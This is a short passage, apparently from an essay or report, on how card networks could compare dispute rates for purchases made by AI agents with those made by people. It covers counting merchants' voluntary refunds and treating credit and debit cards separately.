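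Once card networks can identify purchases made by agents, they could compare the dispute rate for those purchases with the rate for similar purchases people make themselves. The comparison should include voluntary refunds by merchants, because a customer who gets her money back from the shop has no reason to call her bank. It should also separate credit cards from debit cards, since a low dispute rate on debit cards might mean only that customers had no grounds for a dispute.
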